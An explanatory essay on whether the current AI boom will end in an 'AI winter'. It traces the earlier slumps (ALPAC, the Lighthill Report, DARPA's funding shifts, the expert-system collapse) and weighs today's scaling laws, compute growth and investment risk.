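# Will the Current AI Boom Avoid Another AI Winter?

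## What is an AI winter, and what is being claimed?

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence research and interest in it both fall. Histories usually count two. The first came in the 1970s after critical government reviews, and a longer one began in the late 1980s when the market for expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists) collapsed. Funding and interest returned in the 2010s with deep learning and grew much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

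People in the industry disagree about whether this boom will end as the earlier ones did. Goldman (2025), in *We’re not in an ‘AI winter’*, collected views from both sides. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG called a winter a remote possibility and placed the industry in "early spring". Goldman's colleague Jeremy Kahn saw "a few autumnal signs". These views are hard to compare without a definition of "AI winter", so it helps to know what the phrase meant to the people who first used it.

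### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" became popular through a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the printed record of the panel. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two McDermotts who took part. Drew McDermott of Yale moderated and introduced the phrase. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed the best-known expert system of the day, was a speaker.

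Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine a worst case five years ahead, which he said "some" already called the AI Winter. In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, collapses. Japan's rival Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, every startup fails, the big companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott thought neither this scenario nor a milder version very likely. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the passage as a warning but leaves out the sentence in which he says so.

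Many retellings add a chain reaction in which researchers grow pessimistic, the press follows, and funders then cut the money. The encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) credits the name to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, and takes the chain from a later writer, Daniel Crevier. The printed record supports neither attribution. Minsky was not on the panel. His name comes up because Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had just been at a seminar with him. As for the chain, Schank, who was on the panel, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

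Schank described a different mechanism. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed with people who had barely studied the subject. He thought those groups would disappoint, the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and research funding would fall as a result.

John McDermott doubted the last step. He considered four kinds of mistaken expectation, about what AI systems can do, how much training their builders need, how many projects succeed, and how well the finished systems perform. In each case, he thought a disappointed customer would end up better informed and keep paying. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among companies but steady or rising government funding. When a questioner reminded him that DARPA had retreated from speech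 research in the 1970s, he put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

Three years later, DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle, and its leaders then shifted computing research away from AI, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The panel that made the phrase "AI winter" famous had mostly predicted that one would not happen, and Schank, the most pessimistic speaker, came closest to being right. The panellists were arguing about whether disappointment with AI products cuts off money for AI research, a question that is still unresolved.

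### How much cold makes a winter

Haigh also disputes the first of the two standard AI winters. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he accepts that a few elite laboratories may have suffered in the 1970s but finds no sign that the wider field shrank. Membership of the main US special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership of its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Mitchell, by contrast, describes sharp funding cuts and falling enthusiasm in both Britain and the United States. If a winter requires a fall in interest as well as in funding, Haigh's figures cast doubt on whether the 1970s qualify.

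Other histories show that whether a period counts as an AI winter depends heavily on the observer. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) converts earlier published charts of AI's ups and downs to a common scale from +10 (summer) to −10 (winter). The busiest years of research on the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages readable by machines, generally come out as winter. The chart-makers didn't count that work as AI.

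### How developers build and run a model

The current boom rests mainly on large language models, which are neural networks with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Given some text, a model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Mitchell attributes the rise of large neural networks, which began around 2010, to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. In 2021, she named predictive learning and deep reinforcement learning among the field's most promising new areas. Developers now use both, one after the other, to train large language models.

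In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text and code through the network. At each point a training program compares the network's probabilities with the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that fragment more probable. Developers usually measure the result by pretraining loss, the model's average error on text it has not seen. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a one in four chance would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. At one in eight the loss would be about 2.08, so lower is better. Developers use fitted formulas called scaling laws to forecast loss from model size, data and computation. These formulas do not forecast how much useful work a lower loss brings, which is what customers pay for.

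Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A scoring procedure rewards success, and the training program makes the steps that led to it more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the result, but human raters or a second model can also do the scoring. This training can teach a system that only continues text to work through a long problem or operate software as an agent.

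Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers. The same model often does better if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or makes several attempts and keeps the best, but each extra step costs money. A developer pays for a training run once per model but pays for inference at every use, which matters a good deal for whether revenue can cover costs.

Developers can therefore use extra computation in three places. If pretraining starts to give diminishing returns (each unit of input produces a smaller gain than the one before), progress may continue through the other two, so evidence of a stall has to come from what finished models can do.

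### Three different things that can fall

People use the word "winter" when capability progress stalls, research funding falls, or share prices crash. Only the fall in funding is part of the definition. A stall in progress or a crash in share prices may help cause a winter, or may happen without one.

In a capability stall, new models from several leading developers would fail to beat their predecessors for a year or more, despite extra computation. A stall could show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark results into a single scale. It could also show up in models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If both measures stopped rising together, that would be serious evidence of a stall. A single weak release would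 not be serious evidence, nor would a flat score on a test that models have nearly solved, because such a test has little room left to show improvement.

Funding takes longer to judge, because the total has to fall and stay down, and a drop in one part of the field can be misleading. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that funding for one group of office-automation companies fell by 86% in two years and funding for computer vision by 67%. Overall private investment in AI never stayed halved for long, because investors moved their money to the next idea within the field. Private investment excludes government grants, which supported much of AI research in its early decades, so the finding doesn't rule out a winter like the earlier ones. Researchers' job prospects are another sign. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990,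 she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

A cut in capital expenditure, the money companies put into data centres and chips, is hard to classify as either a funding or a finance problem. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, in which 52% expected at least one leading builder of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. Such a cut would show that a company had built too much, or feared it had. It would point to a winter only if research budgets then fell and stayed low. They might, since much AI research runs on the same machines.

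Share prices are the easiest of the three to observe and the easiest to read too much into. A crash means that investors now expect less profit than they did, or will pay less for it, but it doesn't measure what the models can do. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), the investor David Cahn described that year's market falls and wrote that AI capabilities were "jumping upwards" at the same time. He backs young AI companies, so his enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but it would not be odd for share prices to fall while the technology improves. EconoFact notes that railways and the internet eventually brought sizeable returns, after busts in which investment and share prices collapsed and companies that had overinvested ran into distress. According to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), the columnist Ruchir Sharma similarly expects a burst AI bubble to do severe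 damage while AI itself keeps advancing.

Funding and scientific progress also don't always move together. In 1984 a DARPA official told Schank that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, while a former student of Schank's complained that the conference had "no content". In the slump that followed, the science advanced while funding was scarce. Judea Pearl was already rebuilding AI on statistical reasoning by the mid-1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, but the Turing Award committee didn't honour that work until 2011, in its first award for AI in well over a decade.

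### The argument that this time is different

Behind the confident predictions lies an argument that its supporters rarely set out in full. It has three premises:

1. Past winters had identifiable causes.
2. Those causes are now absent or weaker.
3. No new cause of equal force has replaced them.

If all three hold, another winter is unlikely but still possible, because two past winters (or one, if Haigh is right) are weak evidence that the list of causes is complete.

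The proposed causes also differ. Haigh says early AI depended on government agencies because a few well-connected laboratories did most of the work, needed large and expensive computers, and for decades produced little with clear commercial potential. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises a 2008 account by James Hendler, who blames the 1980s winter on a combination of conditions, starting with US government cuts to AI research in the 1970s. He adds that researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, in favour of topics where they had made less progress. Mitchell says the cycle repeats partly because people understand intelligence poorly, and so mistake success on a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence.

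Whether the causes of past AI winters have weakened depends heavily on which list of causes one uses. AI clearly no longer lacks commercial products. But concentration and expensive computers remain. Two companies account for 49% of valuation in Huxiu's data, and computers cost more than ever. If Mitchell is right about overconfidence, better products may even increase it.

The premise that no new cause has appeared is the hardest to establish, since it means ruling out candidates nobody has thought of yet. Some candidates are already known. Huxiu describes a shift in funding from venture capital to the balance sheets and borrowing of very large companies. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how a technology spreads, in which hype and reputation drive demand. Suppliers race to meet that demand, overshoot, and crash. Demand then recovers quickly and the race starts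 again, with each boom and bust generally larger than the last. The paper concludes that disillusionment, a regulatory shock or technological stagnation could set off a new winter. The model shows that such a cycle is possible but doesn't establish that AI is in one.

An article on the website Sify makes a shorter version of the optimistic case that skips the premises. It argues that earlier winters came from broken promises, whereas today's technology is "over-delivering". Even if that description of today's technology is correct, it would not show what caused the slumps of the 1970s and 1980s, which is a question for historians. It would make one suspected cause less of a threat now, but only partly, because even rapid progress will disappoint people if it falls short of what was announced. Useful products don't guarantee that a winter will be avoided either. Digital Equipment Corporation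 said its expert systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but the expert-system market still collapsed.

Capability gains don't rule out a new cause of an AI winter either. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2025 that he felt "really solid" on the technological side but was worried about the economic side. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports his concern that even if the technology keeps all its promises, a company that gets its timing slightly wrong could be in serious trouble. He was criticising competitors, but two months later Fortune (2026) reported his view that a slight miscalculation could sink Anthropic too. Timing is difficult because data centres can take years to set up, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) explains. A company has to commit the money before it knows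 how fast the economic value will grow.

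## What caused the earlier winters?

The argument that this boom is different depends on an accurate account of what went wrong before. Most of the evidence comes from four episodes: machine translation in the 1960s, British AI research after 1973, US defence research in the 1970s, and expert systems in the 1980s. In each one, the machines fell short of what someone had promised, but that wasn't always why funders withdrew.

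### Machine translation and ALPAC

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of simple Russian sentences into readable English. For the next decade, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for attempts to do the same with any scientific text. In 1964 they funded the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them on the results.

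The main obstacle to machine translation was ambiguity. A program that looks up words and applies rules of grammar has no good way to choose between two meanings of the same word. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reprints the output of four systems for a Russian article on space biology. One system printed "onion/bow" because the Russian word means both. Another translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and a third translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". A human translator avoids these mistakes by knowing what the article is about. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, wrote that the work had hit "a semantic barrier" and that an adequate machine would have to understand what it was translating.

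The committee also had test results showing that readers of raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing of the output narrowed the gap but eliminated the savings. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown's project tried to produce useful translations, but the edited versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Human translators were also plentiful. About 500 were looking for work through the government employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

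ALPAC put government spending on machine translation at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, checked the committee's appendix and thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the total included unrelated linguistics and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He also criticises the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with a 1954 demonstration built to handle a few prepared sentences. But he agrees that the translations were poor and the return on the money was low.

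Hutchins credits the ALPAC report with ending substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. But the sponsoring agencies had started to withdraw before it appeared. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that they had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown received nothing after 1963, though work at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. The report seems to have confirmed a retreat that was already under way and made it hard to reverse.

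ALPAC wanted research on language to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the basic study of language with computers. That was more than the average of $2 million a year that machine translation had cost, even by ALPAC's higher figure. His statement went at the front of the published report because a reviewing committee feared that readers would otherwise take the report as a reason to end support for the whole subject. According to Hutchins, the message that reached the public and other scientists was that machine translation was hopeless.

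### Lighthill and the British cuts

In Britain, the Science Research Council paid for most of the work. John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of the field, described it in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* as the main funder of British university science. The council had helped to set up a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh in the 1960s. By the early 1970s, according to Bushell (2025) in *Brain boxes*, it was worried about the lack of results, while Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers. The council commissioned a review from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had never worked on AI and who spent two months on the review.

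The council published Lighthill's survey in 1973 with four replies, and the collection is usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or inferring a chemical's structure. Category C was using computers to model the brain and nervous system. He found respectable but disappointing progress in both. He was most critical of category B, which he called a "bridge" between the other two and which covered robots and programs that played games or moved blocks around a table. He argued that without a convincing bridge, there was no single field of AI to fund.

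Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. If each step of a plan offers ten choices, there are a million possible six-step plans and a million million possible twelve-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Programs got around this only when their designers supplied detailed human knowledge about which possibilities to ignore, which Lighthill considered a serious setback for anyone hoping for general methods. He also pointed out that ordinary engineering was doing well without AI, citing an automatic aircraft landing system, built with classical control methods, that regulators had certified to fail less than once in ten million landings.

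Historians doubt that Lighthill's review was independent. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses his papers to show that the council gave him a "preliminary steer". Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The department was already quarrelling over administration and access to computers. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a senior member, sided with Lighthill in his published reply and left for Sussex in 1974. Agar also notes that Michie had drawn almost the same map of the field in an earlier survey for the council, with a question mark on the bridge.

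A judgement on AI is therefore hard to separate from a judgement on one department. Either way, Britain had few other sources of money, and Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. Williams (2024), in a history of AI at Edinburgh, calls the following years a lean time and reports that the AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. Lighthill, however, claimed in a 1982 letter that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. An introduction to a later online copy of the *Lighthill Report* describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a review meeting in September 1982 led to new funding under the government's Alvey programme.

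### The change in US defence funding

The dates suggest that Lighthill's doubts played at most a small part in the American funding cuts, although many accounts say that they then spread to funders there. The main US funder was DARPA, which in the 1960s was called ARPA and asked few questions. At MIT, a large computing project called Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing.

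That changed in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over the agency's computing office and set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, which he had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. In the same year, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited defence money for basic research to work of "direct and apparent" military use. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973. Both accounts attribute it to public concern, during the Vietnam War, about military influence over universities. Congress wasn't responding to the performance of AI programs, and if the 1969 date is right, it acted well before Lighthill's report appeared, though the National Research Council does count the report as further pressure in the same direction.

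The effect on budgets was smaller than the usual account suggests. The National Research Council found that the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". Researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. Some projects lost support, including the robot work at the Stanford Research Institute.

The best-documented funding cut was to DARPA's speech programme. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow it with five more. His advisers set the goal of a system that could understand a 1,000-word vocabulary spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest and may have exceeded the goal, but nobody had fully settled beforehand how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the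 second five years.

IBM and other companies continued the research, and DARPA returned to it in 1984 with agreed evaluation methods. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the original programme as students, launched dictation software for continuous speech in 1997. The approach was sound, but it needed about twenty years longer than DARPA had been willing to wait.

### Was there a first winter?

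Besides the growing membership of the US special interest group, Haigh cites other evidence against a winter in the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the decade, and researchers founded their own national association in 1979. Haigh suggests that the story of a first winter took hold because members of the elite laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

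These are measures of interest, which can grow while research money shrinks. The National Research Council's finding on the three main laboratories provides some of the missing evidence on funding, but it is based mostly on published accounts and interviews, with little use of agency records. Together, the two sources suggest that American researchers faced stricter conditions in the 1970s while their field kept growing, which falls short of a winter.

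Britain is a stronger candidate for a 1970s winter. Haigh thinks online summaries have done more than scholarly history to spread the story of such a winter. But Michie was already calling the British years after the Lighthill report an "AI winter" in about 1990, in *Lighthill 17 years on*. He was not a neutral witness, since he had lost more from the report than almost anyone, but his account shows that the label, at least for Britain, is older than the web.

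### How an expert system worked

Lighthill had observed that programs succeeded when they contained a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. One of his examples was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Edward Feigenbaum, who led its development, built a research programme on the same observation and later co-founded three companies.

An expert system had two parts, a set of rules and an inference engine that applied them. For example, a rule for assembling computer orders might add a controller if the order included a disk drive but no controller for it. In forward chaining, the engine started with the known facts, found rules whose conditions they satisfied, and added those rules' conclusions to the facts. It repeated this until it could add nothing new. In backward chaining, the engine started with a possible answer, such as a particular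 infection, found the rules that would establish it, and checked whether their conditions held.

Because the two parts were separate, the engine could be reused. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, and kept the rest as an empty "shell" for other subjects. To fill a shell, a specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed experts, turned their answers into rules, and ran test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert for a correction.

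The work continued after a system went into use, because each new product or procedure could make old rules wrong. Someone had to find those rules and check that their replacements agreed with the rest. McCarthy called such systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. By 1989, Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, the best known of which had started with 480 rules. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that customers who had bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it.

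Digital could probably afford a team of 59. Even at $200,000 a person, the team would have cost less than $12 million a year, well below the $40 million the company said it was saving. Few other businesses had a problem large enough and narrow enough to justify such a team.

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives further reasons for the failure. The companies that sold shells had the wrong product, because customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge, and gathering it was most of the cost. Many systems also automated too small a part of the job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it saved little time. In large organisations, the essential technology was usually a database, and stand-alone expert systems did not easily connect to it.

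Senator cites estimates that investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Sales seem to have been modest by comparison. Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections of someone who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, describes a business that never became very large but got more attention than it deserved.

Expert-system technology survived the collapse. Database companies, including Oracle, added rule processing to their products. According to figures cited by the National Research Council, more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use in the late 1990s, and the North American market was worth roughly $250 million a year. The council regards expert systems as a failure to meet expectations as much as a failure of technology.

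### Why cheap workstations destroyed the Lisp machine business

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for handling lists of symbols. Lisp programs constantly create and discard lists, and the work of automatically reclaiming that memory put a heavy load on the computers of the time. Several companies therefore sold workstations with processors designed for Lisp, including Texas Instruments and two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated. The workstations also came with some of the best programming tools then available.

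Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market. Designing a new processor costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand machines or a hundred thousand, so a company with more customers can charge less and pay for its next design sooner. Once an ordinary workstation could run AI software well enough, few customers had reason to pay extra for a specialised one. Senator says the specialised machines "could not keep up".

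Expert-system software moved to cheaper computers. By 1992, buyers could choose from 29 expert-system shells for IBM-compatible personal computers and 11 for the Macintosh. The change in hardware ruined a group of suppliers without making AI less useful. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems later gave researchers enough power to run a rival approach, neural networks with many layers.

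### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments added to the boom because they feared falling behind. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build a new kind of computer that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States to present it as a major economic threat and called for a national programme in response. Britain launched the Alvey programme, and Europe launched ESPRIT, a joint research scheme. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative.

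DARPA won congressional support for Strategic Computing by promising military applications, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. That was wrong for most of the projects, though speech recognition progressed well. Haigh adds that budget cuts under President Reagan reduced the programme. After abandoning the vehicle, DARPA turned to high-performance numerical computing.

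Interest fell as well. Attendance at the American association's conference fell 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to the Huxiu study of AI companies. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) describes the same rise and slump. These figures probably overstate the loss of researchers, because the conference had begun to feel like a trade show by 1984, and the vendors and their customers stopped coming when the boom ended. In July 1990 the *Wall Street Journal* reported slow growth and big cutbacks in the AI industry, as Martin Lam pointed out in a reply printed in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*. By 2010, books used the phrase "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as they had at its peak.

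Funding and interest both fell this time, and the slump lasted for years, so even Haigh calls it a real winter. It did not reach South Korea, where AI funding and the number of publications both rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Hendler's converging causes

In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) blamed the 1980s winter on both government cuts and the neglect of expert systems. He argued that the field could prevent another winter if it acted in time. If both causes were necessary for the 1980s winter, removing one such cause may be enough to prevent another.

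The weak point in this account is that cuts made in the 1970s would have to do their damage more than a decade later. They might have done this by reducing the number of researchers in training, and AI specialists were certainly scarce in the mid-1980s. But a sudden boom would have caused a shortage anyway, and the National Research Council's evidence suggests that the largest American laboratories lost little money. A delayed effect is more plausible in Britain, where research groups did shrink.

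Hendler's charge against researchers is easier to support. Senator counted the titles of conference papers and found that expert systems had disappeared from the main research conference in the years after 1989, while a separate conference for working applications still featured them. Researchers may have had good scientific reasons to move on, but their doing so left expert systems, the field's most useful product, with few defenders among researchers when customers began to complain.

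### The causes, separated

The four episodes point to four causes, which differ in how much they explain.

- Technical limits were present every time, and they were specific: ambiguous words, the combinatorial explosion, and the cost of keeping rules up to date. They did the most damage where customers had a cheaper alternative, such as a human translator or ordinary control engineering. DARPA's speech programme shows that a funder can also give up on a method that later works.

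- Dependence on few funders made it possible for a small number of officials to turn doubt into a cut. It also exposed researchers to decisions that had little to do with AI, such as the Mansfield Amendment and Reagan's budgets. It explains less about the expert-system market, which had many corporate customers. They had bought similar products and ran into similar problems, so having many of them gave little protection.

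- Hardware change mattered mainly in the 1980s. It destroyed the companies that made Lisp machines, but most of what those machines did could move to cheaper computers. On its own it would have caused a failure of suppliers, not a winter.

- Overpromising came before every slump, but it can't be a sufficient cause. Haigh points out that computer scientists also made overly optimistic forecasts about graphics and databases, and that both fields eventually surpassed them. Large promises made the disappointment worse when the technology failed to catch up before the funders lost patience.

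## What is new about the present boom?

The structural argument for the present boom starts from the fact that language models, unlike expert systems, do not need new hand-written rules for every subject. One training procedure can produce a model that translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, and developers can improve it by adding data and computation without learning more about medicine. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes most techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing one simple process, training a predictor on a very large corpus.

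### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for general methods in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes them. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. Expert systems, which Sutton doesn't mention, also fit the pattern well.

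Another of his examples is DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s, in which statistical methods did better than programs containing knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. DARPA cancelled the work anyway, which counts against the idea that the lesson rules out winters.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern but asks what range of problems it applies to. Most paid work lacks the exact rules and undisputed winner of chess and Go.

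The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that today's method is as general as it looks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, which teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Building these environments is a little like knowledge engineering, but a knowledge engineer wrote down the expert's method, whereas an environment supplies tasks and a score, and the model has to find its own method. The environments are therefore consistent with Sutton's lesson, since he wanted systems that could discover things for themselves. But somebody still has to pay for them skill by skill, which makes generality more expensive than it sounds.

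In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits much of the recent improvement to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verification, and less to bigger models. The tools clearly matter, but they also fit Sutton's claim that search and learning are the two methods that scale, because generating many attempts and keeping the ones that pass a test is a form of search.

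### The scaling-law formula

Sutton described a pattern without putting numbers on it. Scaling laws do that for pretraining. The standard formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model from the same study:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss that the formula predicts.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
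- D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words).
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the penalties for having a small model and too little data.
- a and b are exponents that set how fast those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

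The researchers trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and chose the values of E, A, B, a and b that best reproduced the models' losses. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found and corrected errors in these estimates.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model means less data. If the developer always chooses the best split, the formula implies that the reducible loss, L − E, falls as C^−c, where C is the computation and c = ab/(a + b). The original 2022 exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give c ≈ 0.154. Ten times the computation then cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70. Fits from 2020 gave c ≈ 0.05, in which case the same tenfold increase cuts it by only 11%.

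Technology did not improve enough between 2020 and 2022 to explain the difference in the scaling exponents reported in those years. The simple power laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had no floor, so they treated all of the loss as reducible. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Data and tokenization also affect the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for small models and cites both as differences from the 2022 study.

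| Fit | Exponent c | Reducible loss removed by ten times the computation | Computation needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, with no floor | 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.093 | 19% | about 1,700 times |
| 2022, original estimates | 0.154 | 30% | about 90 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, refit of the 2022 data | 0.178 | 34% | about 50 times |

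Under the refitted values, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens should have a loss of about 2.13, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the computation lowers the loss to 2.02, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.95. Each increase removes a third of the reducible loss, so the second lowers the total by less than the first, even though it takes ten times as much computation.

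Optimists and pessimists can both use this formula. Optimists can argue that it makes progress predictable. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. DARPA had no comparable way to predict progress when it committed five years of funding to speech research in 1971.

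Pessimists see diminishing returns in the same formula. If one halving of the reducible loss takes 90 times the computation, two take 8,100 times. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it, a remark quoted in *LLM progress*. He meant it as good news, but a logarithm also means that each equal gain takes a multiple of the resources already used. Reinforcement learning seems to behave similarly. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs", in which equal gains require multiplying the number of training steps.

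Neither reading shows how much a lower loss will increase the useful work a model can do. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in capability as models approach the floor, but he says nobody knows where the floor is.

### How well the formula has held up

Newer work supports the claim that the method is general. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the same formula to models of gene activity in single cells, and *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted it to models of particle collisions. The exponents were quite different from those for language. In the particle study, for instance, extra data helped much less.

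Barkeshli and colleagues went further and used data with no meaning at all. They trained small networks to predict random walks, sequences made by hopping at random between connected points. Loss still fell as a power law, even though neither the walks nor the network of points contained any power laws. Power-law improvement therefore seems to come from this kind of learning rather than from a special property of language.

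The formula is less reliable for long-range forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions got worse as the gap widened between the small training runs used for fitting and the larger runs being predicted. *Skaling* (2026) offers a revised formula. The revision cut the error on the most distant predictions from 9.8 to 1.6 when both formulas were fitted to a restricted set of runs, but it barely helped when they were fitted to the full set.

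Scaling laws have also misled developers before. The 2020 work recommended putting most extra computation into larger models, and developers built GPT-3 and other large models on that basis. The 2022 study found that data should grow just as fast as model size. Barkeshli and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether researchers counted the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the 2022 advice robust, so the formula is a good guide to splitting a budget between model size and data, but forecasting several more years of growth relies on it for more than that.

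### How fast computation is growing

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Growth at that rate removes about 22% of the reducible loss each year with the 2022 exponent, or about 8% with the 2020 exponent, even if nothing else improves.

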